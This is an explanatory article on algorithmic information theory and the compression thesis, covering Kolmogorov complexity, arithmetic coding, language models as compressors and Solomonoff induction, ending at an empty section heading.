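# Algorithmic information theory and the idea that compression is intelligence

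## Kolmogorov complexity: the shortest program and why it cannot be computed

Algorithmic information theory is a branch of mathematics that measures the information in a single object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded it independently in the 1960s. It draws on Claude Shannon's information theory, which deals with the average length of messages from a random source, and on Alan Turing's theory of computation, which defines what counts as a program.

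The theory also underlies the compression thesis, the claim that how well a mind or machine compresses data is, or closely tracks, its intelligence or understanding. The reasoning is that shortening a description requires finding some regularity in the data, and finding regularities is a large part of what people mean by understanding. Judging how far the thesis holds first requires a definition of the best possible compression of an object, which Kolmogorov complexity provides.

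A string is a finite sequence of symbols, here 0s and 1s. Every computer file is one already, so a text, a picture or a table of measurements counts as a string. A program is a string too, made up of instructions and any data that come with them. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including a simulation of any other computer; an ordinary laptop qualifies if one ignores the limits of its memory. Fix one universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and stop. (Many authors write C(x) for this and keep K(x) for a variant in which no program is the beginning of another. The variant comes out slightly larger, by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, and the difference does not affect anything below.)

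A string of a million bits that alternates 010101 throughout has a short program. The program needs only a loop that prints "01" and the number of repetitions, 500,000, which takes 19 bits in binary. The whole program might be a few hundred bits long, and a string twice as long would need only one more bit. For a string that records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the entire string and prints it, so the string's complexity is about a million bits. A string's appearance is a poor guide to its complexity. The digits of pi seem patternless, yet a short program can compute them one after another. Chaitin compares pi with a random number of a million digits in *The Limits of Reason*.

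### Changing the machine

K(x) depends on the choice of U, since some tasks are easier to program on one computer than on another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let V be a second universal machine. Someone can write, once and for all, a translator π: a string of instructions that makes U behave like V. If U receives the translator followed by a program p meant for V, it produces whatever V would have produced, so U(πp) = V(p). Now let p be V's shortest program for x. Then πp is a program for x on U, and

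K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |π|,

where |π| is the length of the translator. That length has nothing to do with x. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse inequality, so the two complexities differ by at most a constant, however long the string. In the version that Chaitin, in *Leibniz, Information, Math and Physics*, uses, the translator is simply a description of the other machine in the programming language LISP.

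The theorem depends on what "universal" means. *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a machine that runs a program only if the program is written out twice in a row. This machine can still run everything, but each program must be twice as long as necessary, so the gap in program length between it and a normal machine grows without limit. The definition of K therefore requires a machine that can imitate any other by adding a fixed prefix to that machine's programs.

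The constant hardly matters for long strings. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, two machines agree to within one per cent on a string whose complexity is a million bits. For a 100-bit string, the same constant makes the measurement meaningless, and it is possible to design a machine on which any chosen short string has a one-bit program. Vitányi makes a similar objection to a popular method that estimates the complexity of very short strings from how often small machines output them. The complexities in question are below about 20 bits, but the theorem that justifies the method holds only up to a constant, which Vitányi puts at far more than 100. The choice of machine also causes disputes wherever people try to base probabilities on program length.

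### How many strings have short programs

Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, as counting shows. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than 10 bits has fewer than n − 10 bits, and the number of such programs is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11), which is one less than 2^(n−10). Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^10, or 1,024, can be shortened by more than 10 bits. For 20 bits, the proportion is below one in a million. The million coin tosses almost certainly have no short program, because the tosses are equally likely to produce any string and nearly all strings are incompressible.

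The argument does not depend on how the machine works, so it holds for any lossless compressor. A compressor that shortens some files has to lengthen others. Compression software is useful because the files people keep are a tiny and very atypical selection of all possible strings, and every such program relies on a guess about which regularities those files will contain.

### Theories as programs

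The founders of this measure had different aims. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, recount that Solomonoff came first, seeking a general theory of inductive reasoning, or how to predict the continuation of a sequence, and set out the basic ideas in a technical report of November 1960 and a two-part paper of 1964. Program length was a by-product of that work, needed to give every string a prior probability (the universal prior), and Solomonoff proved the invariance theorem in the process. Kolmogorov, who published in 1965, wanted to measure the information in an individual object and explain what makes a string random. Kolmogorov later described the discovery as made "independently from and simultaneously with R. Solomonoff", and Solomonoff's papers began to attract notice through Kolmogorov's references to them from 1968 on. Chaitin, who claims to have had the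 idea at fifteen, published in 1966 and 1969 and was also looking for a definition of randomness. Gács and Vitányi ask whether "Solomonoff complexity" would be a fairer name, but accept that the usual one is established.

Chaitin (1974) applies the measure to science in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*. He treats a scientist's observations as a string and a theory as a program that calculates the string. The best theory is then the shortest program that reproduces the observations so far, which expresses Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation, in terms of bits. A program as long as the observations is worthless as a theory, because a program that just prints them always exists. If no shorter program exists, the observations are random, and the scientist has no theory in the proper sense and can only show a colleague the data.

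Chaitin proposed that the shortest program is the best one both for understanding observations and for predicting new ones. The definition of K, however, covers only reproducing data already in hand. Showing that short programs also predict well requires a separate proof, which Solomonoff's work provides under stated assumptions.

The slogan came almost three decades later, when Chaitin defended the thesis that "comprehension is compression" in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity* (2002), a talk for a meeting of the German Philosophical Society in Bonn. Chaitin kept this word order in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* and in the March 2006 *Scientific American* article that gives the example of pi, and used the variant "understanding is compression" in between. Hector Zenil reversed the phrase in the title *Compression is Comprehension,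 and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Digital Computation* (2019). The order matters if "is" is read in only one direction. Chaitin's wording fits the view that whoever understands something has a short theory of it. The compression thesis also needs the converse, that whoever has the short description understands, and Chaitin's picture of the scientist includes no separate argument for that.

Chaitin credits the central idea to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686, Leibniz imagines someone jotting down points on paper at random and says that some geometric line with a definite rule will pass through all of them in the order they were drawn. The mere existence of a rule therefore does not show that the points are orderly. Leibniz adds that when the rule is extremely complex, whatever conforms to it "passes for irregular", and that God has chosen the world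 that is simplest in hypotheses and richest in phenomena. This resembles the idea that a theory must be shorter than its data, but "debt" is a generous word for the connection, since Chaitin reports finding the passage long after the theory was complete, through a 1932 book by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, while preparing the Bonn talk. Chaitin had read another of Weyl's books as a teenager, but found the point less sharply made there.

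Arthur (2021), in *Leibniz as a precursor to Chaitin's Algorithmic Information Theory*, critically examines the claims that Leibniz anticipated the idea of a computer program, the information-theoretic notion of complexity and the idea of irreducibility. Leibniz thought that only simple rules count as laws, but he had no measure of simplicity, and Chaitin concedes that Leibniz never connected the different ideas. Chaitin's translation also makes the case look slightly stronger, because it renders "irrégulier" as "random" in one place where the standard English version has "irregular". Leibniz looks more like an opponent of irreducible facts, which are truths with no explanation shorter than themselves. He held that everything true is true for a reason, and Chaitin presents the existence of irreducible facts as a blow to that principle.

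### Why no program computes K

Chaitin remembers a programming course at Columbia University in the early 1960s in which students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. They could beat one another's records, but they never came close to proving that a program was the shortest possible, which turned out to be difficult in principle.

We cannot compute K(x) by running every program up to about the length of x and keeping the shortest one that prints x, because some programs run forever and Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for identifying them. The following argument shows that no other method can compute K either, even one that avoids running programs.

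Suppose that a 5,000-bit program could compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose also that those 5,000 bits include a short loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a given number N. Let N be one million. Writing a million in binary takes 20 bits, so the finished program has about 5,020. It will find a string to print, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. That string then has a program of about 5,020 bits, but the loop printed it because its shortest program is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the 5,000-bit program cannot exist. The same argument rules out larger programs. For a program of a billion bits, N can be a trillion, which takes 40 bits to write.

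Chaitin uses Berry's paradox to explain why K cannot be computed. The paradox concerns "the smallest positive integer that cannot be defined" in fewer than a billion characters, a phrase that itself defines the number in far fewer. In English the paradox only shows that "define" is vague, but when it is restated in terms of programs every term is exact, so the assumption that K is computable must be false.

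A program can still get K right for some strings, but Vitányi proves that it cannot do so for infinitely many, even if it is allowed to give no answer for the rest. One can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs up to slightly more than the length of x in parallel, one step at a time, and recording the length of the shortest that has printed x so far. This length never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). Nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet stop and print x. However long one waits, the recorded length is still too high for infinitely many strings.

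An ordinary file compressor also gives an upper bound on K, because the compressed file together with the decompressor is a program for the original. Vitányi, who has used compressors in this way, assumes that natural data contain mainly the regularities that a good compressor finds and no hidden patterns like the digits of pi. If so, the compressed length is close to K. The assumption seems fair for many kinds of file, though no test on the file itself could confirm it. The statistical methods Minimum Message Length and Minimum Description Length instead replace K with code lengths that a computer can calculate.

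No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, but an algorithm can narrow the search. Vitányi reports that Bauwens, Makhlin, Vereshchagin and Zimand found an algorithm that turns any string of n bits into a list of roughly n² candidates. At least one candidate is a program for the string that is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest, but one cannot in general tell which.

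Complexity cannot be approximated from below in the same way. As Ishkuvatov and Musatov (2019) recall in *On Approximate Uncomputability of the Kolmogorov Complexity Function*, any computable lower estimate of complexity stays under some fixed constant. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem extends this limit to mathematical proof. A sound formal system with n bits of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than n + c, where c is a constant. All but finitely many strings exceed that bound, so the system cannot prove infinitely many true statements of this form.

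### The shortest program under a time limit

Chaitin deliberately ignored running time, and argued in Bonn that minimum information matters more than minimum time. But time is most of the difficulty in finding the short program. In their October 2026 survey, *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira accept that classical Kolmogorov complexity is philosophically relevant but deny that it is by itself "an adequate foundation for computational learning".

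Kolmogorov complexity becomes computable when programs are given a time limit. The time-bounded version, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x, such as its square. It can be found by running every program up to slightly more than the length of x, stopping each after t steps, and keeping the shortest that has printed x. This search always finds the right answer, but it is useless in practice because a string of 300 bits already requires more than 10^90 runs. In the 1960s, Soviet mathematicians were asking whether any method is faster than brute force for this problem. Liu and Pass (2020) recount this history in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* and give their own answer, which ties the question to cryptography.

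A one-way function is fast to compute but infeasible to invert, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Computing the product takes an instant, but nobody knows a fast method for recovering the primes from it on an ordinary computer. Private-key encryption, digital signatures and pseudorandom generators are possible if and only if one-way functions exist. Candidates are in wide use, but proving that any of them works seems out of reach for now. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, such a proof would imply P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

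Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every fast algorithm, including those that make random choices, gets K^t wrong on at least one in p(n) of the strings of n bits, once n is large enough. By the counting argument, an algorithm that always answers n is nearly right for nearly all strings, so the requirement has to be modest, and the whole difficulty lies in doing slightly better than that algorithm.

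One half of the proof is short enough to sketch. Consider the function that takes a number ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with whatever the program printed. It is fast to compute. Suppose someone could invert it. To find K^t(z) for a string z, ask the inverter for a 1-bit program that prints z, then a 2-bit program, and so on; the first success gives the complexity and the shortest program with it. So if K^t is hard, the function is hard to invert. (Some further work turns "hard on a small share of inputs" into "hard on nearly all".)

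The other half starts from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. Its output has low complexity, since the seed and the generator's code make up a short program for it, whereas coin tosses have high complexity. A fast method for computing K^t would therefore tell the two apart. But a generator's outputs can be so rare among all strings that an algorithm could err on every one of them and still do very well on average. Liu and Pass solved this by constructing a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough that any algorithm that does well on average must get many of them right.

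If one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes, a short, fast program can expand a 256-bit seed into a million bits that no fast compressor will noticeably shrink. Failing to compress a file therefore does not show that it lacks structure. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that, under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn arbitrary circuits of moderate size from examples, even if it only has to succeed on average. They see no conflict with the success of machine learning, because the systems in use are not guaranteed to learn arbitrary circuits.

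The 2020 result concerns average strings. In *One-way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass have since reopened the question of whether it would be enough for K^t to be hard on some strings. Goldberg and colleagues list another open problem that bears more directly on the compression thesis. They ask whether a fast method for estimating K^t would also make the problems in NP, which include many search and optimisation tasks, easy at least on typical inputs. They write that a positive answer would, in a certain sense, make compression the basis of planning and decision-making as well as prediction.

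## Arithmetic coding: how prediction and compression convert into each other

A program that predicts well can also compress well, and the conversion requires no search for shortest programs. It rests on Shannon's theory instead of Kolmogorov's. In Shannon's theory, as Goldberg and colleagues note, the information in a message depends on the probability that some source produces it. A source can be anything that yields strings with definite probabilities, such as a coin or a random draw from the pages of the internet. The two theories can give different results for the same file. For example, a short program can generate the digits of pi, but a predictor that only counts how often each digit occurs saves no space on them.

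### Codewords and their lengths

A code replaces each possible message with a string of bits, its codeword. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code, so a reader can split the stream 110010 in only one way, into 110, 0 and 10.

Short codewords are in limited supply. Put "0." in front of a codeword and read the result as a binary fraction. The fractions that begin with 10 fill the interval from 0.5 to 0.75, and in general those that begin with a given codeword of L bits fill an interval of width 2^(−L). In a prefix-free code these intervals cannot overlap, because a fraction inside two of them would begin with two codewords, and the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. All the intervals lie between 0 and 1, so their widths add up to at most 1:

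2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies it, one can lay intervals of the corresponding widths side by side, widest first, and read off a prefix-free code. The widths for the four codewords above add up to the maximum, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so shortening one codeword would require lengthening another.

Now suppose that a source produces message i with probability pᵢ. The lengths that minimise the average, if fractions of a bit are allowed, are Lᵢ = −log2 pᵢ, so a message half as likely gets one more bit. To see why, take any prefix-free code and write qᵢ for 2^(−Lᵢ). Its average length exceeds that of the ideal lengths by

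p₁ log2(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log2(p₂/q₂) + …

Since ln t ≤ t − 1, this sum is at least (Σpᵢ − Σqᵢ)/ln 2. The p's add up to 1 and, by the Kraft inequality, the q's add up to at most 1, so the excess is never negative. The average of the ideal lengths is the entropy of the source, and no prefix-free code can have a shorter average length. Shannon established this limit in 1948.

Codewords have whole numbers of bits, which can waste a lot of space. For example, if a source produces "a" with probability 0.75 and "b" with probability 0.25, the ideal codeword lengths are 0.415 bits and 2 bits, and the entropy is 0.811 bits per symbol. But each codeword needs at least one bit, so encoding the symbols separately saves nothing. Arithmetic coding avoids this waste by encoding the entire string as one codeword.

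### The method, step by step

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) traces the idea of arithmetic coding to Shannon's 1948 paper. Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco turned it into a practical algorithm in 1976. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it once for each symbol. At every step, the predictor supplies a probability for each possible next symbol. The encoder divides the current interval among these symbols in alphabetical order, in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part for the symbol that occurred.

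For the string "aab", with the probabilities above:

- The first "a" keeps the lower three quarters of the interval, from 0 to 0.75.
- The second "a" keeps the lower three quarters of that, from 0 to 0.5625.
- The "b" keeps the upper quarter of what remains, from 0.421875 to 0.5625.

The final width is 0.140625, which is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, the probability of the string. The string's ideal code length is therefore 2.83 bits. To get the codeword, the encoder rounds 2.83 up to 3, adds 1, and writes down the first 4 binary digits after the point in the interval's midpoint. The midpoint is 0.4921875, or 0.0111111 in binary, so the codeword is 0111.

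The extra bit makes sure that the codeword identifies the interval. The fractions that begin with 0111 run from 0.4375 to 0.5, which is inside the interval for "aab". For any string with probability p, the codeword's block of fractions is at most p/2 wide and contains the interval's midpoint, so the block fits inside the interval. Different strings have separate intervals, so no codeword is the beginning of another.

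The decoder reads 0111 as the fraction 0.4375 and runs the same predictor as the encoder. The first boundary between "a" and "b" is at 0.75, and 0.4375 is below it, so the first symbol is "a". The decoder then narrows its interval exactly as the encoder did. The next boundary is at 0.5625, so the second symbol is also "a". The third is at 0.421875, and 0.4375 is above it, so the third symbol is "b". In this example, the encoder and decoder are both given the string's length of three symbols. In general, a special end symbol with its own probability marks where to stop.

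The probabilities in this example are fixed, but they can change from symbol to symbol. The predictor can use all the earlier symbols, because the decoder has already recovered them when it needs the next prediction. Any sequential predictor works, from a table of letter frequencies to a large neural network.

### What a wrong prediction costs

Let Q(x) be the probability that the predictor gives to a whole string x, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive symbols. By the construction above, the codeword for x has at most −log2 Q(x) + 2 bits, and −log2 Q(x) is the predictor's log loss on x. If the source really produces strings with probabilities P(x), averaging over the source gives

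expected length ≤ H(P) + D(P‖Q) + 2.

H(P) is the entropy, and no code can have a shorter average length. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log2(P(x)/Q(x)), the same excess that appeared in the argument about ideal lengths. It is the predictor's excess log loss, and it is zero only if the predictor's probabilities match those of the source. The first two terms add up to the cross-entropy.

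The last 2 bits are added once per string, not once per symbol. They make arithmetic coding inefficient for a string as short as "aab", which takes only three bits if one writes "a" as 0 and "b" as 1. For a thousand symbols from the same source, the expected length is at most about 813 bits. Using the same predictor on a fair coin, with "a" for heads and "b" for tails, would take an average of 1.21 bits per toss instead of 1, so the compressed file would be about a fifth longer than the original.

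A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters to reduce its cross-entropy on a large body of text. The entropy of the text does not depend on the model, so each reduction lowers the excess over that entropy and shortens the arithmetic code by the same amount. Training therefore minimises code length, even if no one runs the coder. Adapting a model to a particular kind of text can shorten the code further. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) roughly halved the compressed size of text written by language models by adding small components trained on text from the same domain.

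The decoder has to reproduce the encoder's probabilities exactly, which is difficult with large models. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A tiny difference can make the decoder get one token wrong, which changes the context for every later prediction. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short pieces of Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro and decompressed them on another with a different chip, using the same Llama 3.1 model on both. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed correctly.

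Adler and Tang's remedy is to round the probabilities coarsely enough for both machines to get the same values. An extra bit signals to the decoder when a probability is so close to a rounding boundary that the machines might round it differently. This bit is nearly always 0, so it compresses well. At the most tolerant setting every file decoded correctly, but in a larger test on Wikipedia articles that setting raised the compressed size from 7.0 to 20.9 per cent of the original. The common compression program gzip compressed the articles to 47.6 per cent.

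### From code lengths back to probabilities

A compressor also defines probabilities. If it gives a string a codeword of L bits, assign that string the probability 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality these numbers add up to at most 1, so they are a legitimate set of probabilities, with perhaps a little left over. (Solomonoff's universal prior applies the same formula to programs.)

A predictor, however, needs the probability of the next symbol. Calculating it from the probabilities of whole strings means adding up all the strings that continue in each possible way, and their number grows exponentially. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) instead adds each possible next symbol to the data so far, compresses the result, and gives the most probability to the symbols that lengthen the compressed file least. When gzip was used this way to complete the right half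 of a photograph, the result was much noisier than a language model's, though neither was coherent.

Mazor and colleagues identify a weakness of the shortcut. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the weights that the shortcut assigns are always powers of two. If the true probabilities of two symbols are 0.6 and 0.4, the prediction is off by a fixed amount at every symbol, and the total error grows in proportion to the length of the string.

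Their own construction incurs the error only once, but it requires a compressor that preserves order, meaning that if one string comes before another alphabetically, its codeword does too. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out its intervals alphabetically. Mazor and colleagues prove that an efficient predictor whose expected log loss is within δ bits of the minimum gives an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ + 2 bits of the entropy. Conversely, an efficient order-preserving compressor within δ bits of the entropy gives an efficient predictor within δ bits of the minimum.

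In the second half of the proof, the decompressor is given random bits. The bits start with a given L-bit codeword with probability 2^(−L), so the decompressor outputs the corresponding string with at least that probability. Strings that begin with "aa" are adjacent in alphabetical order, so if the code preserves order, the random inputs that decode to them form one unbroken block. Two binary searches locate the ends of the block, and its width is the probability of "aa". Dividing the width of the block for "aab" by the width of the block for "aa" gives the probability that "b" follows "aa".

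If one-way functions exist, then so do pseudorandom generators, and the equivalence fails without the order condition. Mazor and colleagues consider files made of a generator's 2n-bit output followed by the n-bit seed that produced it. The compressor keeps only the seed, and the decompressor runs the generator on it to recover the rest. Both steps are fast, and the compressed length equals the entropy, so no code does better.

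A predictor has to read the file from the beginning, where the generator's output comes before the seed. No efficient predictor can do noticeably better on that output than on coin tosses, so its log loss is close to one bit for each of those 2n symbols. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the entropy by nearly n bits or more, about a third of the length of the file. If the seed came first, this excess would disappear, because the predictor could run the generator and predict every later symbol with certainty.

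An efficient predictor always provides an efficient compressor, but the theorem shows that a source can have a perfect, fast compressor even though no efficient program can predict it well. The files in the theorem are contrived, and the result does not show that ordinary text resembles them. Mazor and colleagues also show that the gap between compression and prediction depends on cryptography. If one-way functions did not exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, any efficient near-optimal compressor for data that a fast program can generate would yield a near-optimal predictor.

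### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues also measured how well language models compress. They fed the models a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The largest model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on text. They also trained small models on Wikipedia alone. For comparison, they used gzip, the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, and the last column adds the size of the model, at two bytes per parameter.

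| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Small model (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla better figures, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 for speech. It beats PNG and FLAC on either set of numbers.)

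The text result is less surprising, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. Images and speech were a harder test, and the small model more than doubled the size of those files. Delétang and colleagues attribute the large model's success to in-context learning, its ability to learn the statistics of unfamiliar data from the part of the sequence it has already processed.

The ranking reverses if the size of the model is counted. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so at these rates it would have to compress nearly 600 gigabytes of similar text before it overtook gzip. Leaving the parameters out is reasonable if sender and receiver both have the model. It is misleading when measuring how much regularity someone has found in the data, because a large enough model could contain the data itself. Minimum Message Length and Minimum Description Length count the length of a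 model's description when comparing models.

Later work found two ways to avoid adding a large model's parameters to the compressed file. The first is to train the model on the file during compression. The decoder repeats the same training while decompressing, so the sender transmits the training procedure but no parameters. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that methods based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, need 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text, while gzip needs 2.58. The second way is to train much smaller models on more data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained models of at most 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio. Their best model compressed audio from new sources to 49 per cent of its original size, counting the model's parameters, compared with 54 per cent for FLAC.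 But these small models compressed worse than standard compressors on any type of data missing from their training.

The speech result depended heavily on the format of the recordings. Delétang and colleagues had used 8-bit audio, which almost nobody distributes. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) tested Llama 2, a model trained on text, on twelve sets of recordings at 8, 16 and 24 bits. It compressed less than FLAC on all but one set. On 16-bit recordings from the same speech collection that Delétang and colleagues used, Llama 2 compressed the files to about 61 per cent of their original size and FLAC to about 57. Models that Long and colleagues trained on audio beat FLAC at 8 and 16 bits, but at 24 bits their compression rate was 9 per cent lower than FLAC's. One explanation they offer is that the lowest bits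 of 24-bit recordings contain mostly noise, which FLAC may already encode almost as well as possible.

### Compression and benchmark scores

None of this establishes that a model that compresses better is also better at other tasks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it is, using 31 language models, in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They defined "intelligence" as the average score on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For these three areas they collected web pages, code and mathematical papers, respectively, with about 100 million characters or more for each area. They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have been trained on, and measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress it.

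Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the points fell close to a straight line. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area (−1 would be a perfect line). It was markedly weaker when the text did not match the task, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of general web pages, so "compression" in the title means compression of suitably chosen text. Huang and colleagues also left three Qwen models, which had all scored above the line, out of the mathematics fit after a separate test suggested that these models had trained on benchmark questions.

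The study covers only base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, and only tasks with fairly short inputs. Models with more parameters and more training data also tend to both compress better and score higher, so the line relating the two does not show that better compression causes the higher scores.

The linear relationship did not hold in a later test on programming. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the original comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They then broadened the benchmarks to cover several programming languages and to test explaining, repairing and reasoning about code as well as writing it. They also gave every model a little extra training so that badly formatted answers would not distort the scores. After these changes, bits per character correlated strongly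 (−0.956) with the logarithm of the score. The same saving in bits therefore adds more points to a strong model's score than to a weak one's. The fit was looser for individual tasks and poor for the database language SQL, which they attributed to training data dominated by Python.

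## Solomonoff induction: prediction weighted by program length

Arithmetic coding turns any sequential predictor into a compressor, but it doesn't specify which predictor to use. Solomonoff wanted one predictor for every kind of data. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence, he posed the problem as continuing a sequence from its initial segment. Gács and Vitányi recount that John McCarthy suggested finding a machine that produces the initial segment and taking whatever it prints next as the prediction. But many machines produce the same segment and then continue it differently, so the suggestion needs a rule for weighting their predictions.

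Solomonoff's 1960 report proposed a rule for assigning probabilities to strings. If the shortest program for a string has n bits, the string gets the probability 2^(−n), so a string whose shortest program has 20 bits is 1,024 times as probable as one whose shortest program has 30. These numbers do not work as probabilities because their sum can be infinite. There are 2^n possible programs of n bits, so if each produced a different string, the probabilities would add up to 1 for every value of n. To compensate, the report added a factor that shrinks as strings get longer. The rule also yields only powers of two, so the odds between two continuations can be 2 to 1 or 4 to 1 but never 3 to 2. It ignores every program except the shortest, even if thousands of slightly longer ones produce the same string. The probabilities also depend on the choice of computer, though the invariance theorem limits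 that dependence.

### Summing over all programs

Solomonoff's 1964 paper moved towards a better formula, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, gave it its present form around 1970. It uses a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one symbol at a time, without ever erasing anything. Feed this machine coin tosses. The universal prior M(x) is the chance that its output begins with x:

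M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A program counts only if no shorter beginning of it already makes the machine print x. No program in the sum is then the beginning of another, so the Kraft inequality keeps the total at or below 1. After the data x, the predictor gives the next symbol y the probability M(xy)/M(x), which need not be a power of two. (These probabilities can add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Solomonoff always rescaled them, and argued about it at length with Levin.)

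The formula combines two old rules. The first is Occam's razor, which it applies by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The second is to keep every theory that fits the observations, so a program drops out of the sum only when its output contradicts the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the second rule's association with Epicurus to a paper by Ming Li and Vitányi.

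Suppose only three programs reproduce the data so far. Two of them, 20 and 22 bits long, output 0 next, and the third, 30 bits long, outputs 1. Their weights are in the ratio 1,024 to 256 to 1, so the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 1/1,281, or about 0.08 per cent.

If a 1 does appear, the two shorter programs are ruled out and all further predictions come from the 30-bit program. The log loss on that 1 is log2 1,281, or 10.3 bits. The log loss on the data before it was −log2 M(x), or 19.7 bits. The total is 30 bits, exactly the length of the remaining program, and it does not increase further if that program is right.

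### The convergence theorem

The same accounting works when the data are partly random. Let P be a source whose probabilities a program can compute, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest program that turns coin tosses into strings with those probabilities. The machine's random input begins with that program with probability 2^(−K(P)). When it does, the machine behaves like the source, and its output begins with x with probability P(x). Therefore

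M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(P)) × P(x).

This property is dominance. Taking logarithms gives

−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + K(P).

The left side is the log loss of Solomonoff's predictor, and −log2 P(x) is the log loss of a predictor that knows the source exactly. Solomonoff's loss exceeds the other by at most K(P) bits, regardless of the length of x.

Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 turns this into a statement about the predicted probabilities. If the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities are added up over an infinite sequence, their expected total is finite. In *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, a 2003 lecture, Solomonoff recalled that he had long been unable to prove that his method was accurate. He found the proof by strengthening a result in a paper by David Willis, which a journal had asked him to review in 1968. In a later version of the theorem by the computer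 scientist Marcus Hutter, the expected total for the probability of a 0 in a binary sequence is at most about 0.35 × K(P), plus a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, this means that the prediction is off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 places, on average, in the whole infinite sequence. Those places can fall anywhere, so the theorem guarantees little about a short sequence from a complicated source.

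Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence in which the binary digits of pi alternate with coin tosses. No short program prints this particular sequence, because the tosses are incompressible. But a short program can compute the digits of pi and copy a bit of its random input into every other place, so K(P) is small. Solomonoff's predictor therefore eventually assigns probability near 1/2 to each toss and near 1 to each correct digit of pi, without being given the alternating pattern in advance.

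Chaitin's picture of theories as programs gave no reason to expect programs that fit past data to predict new data. The theorem gives one, if the source is computable and the data are long compared with K(P).

### The choice of machine

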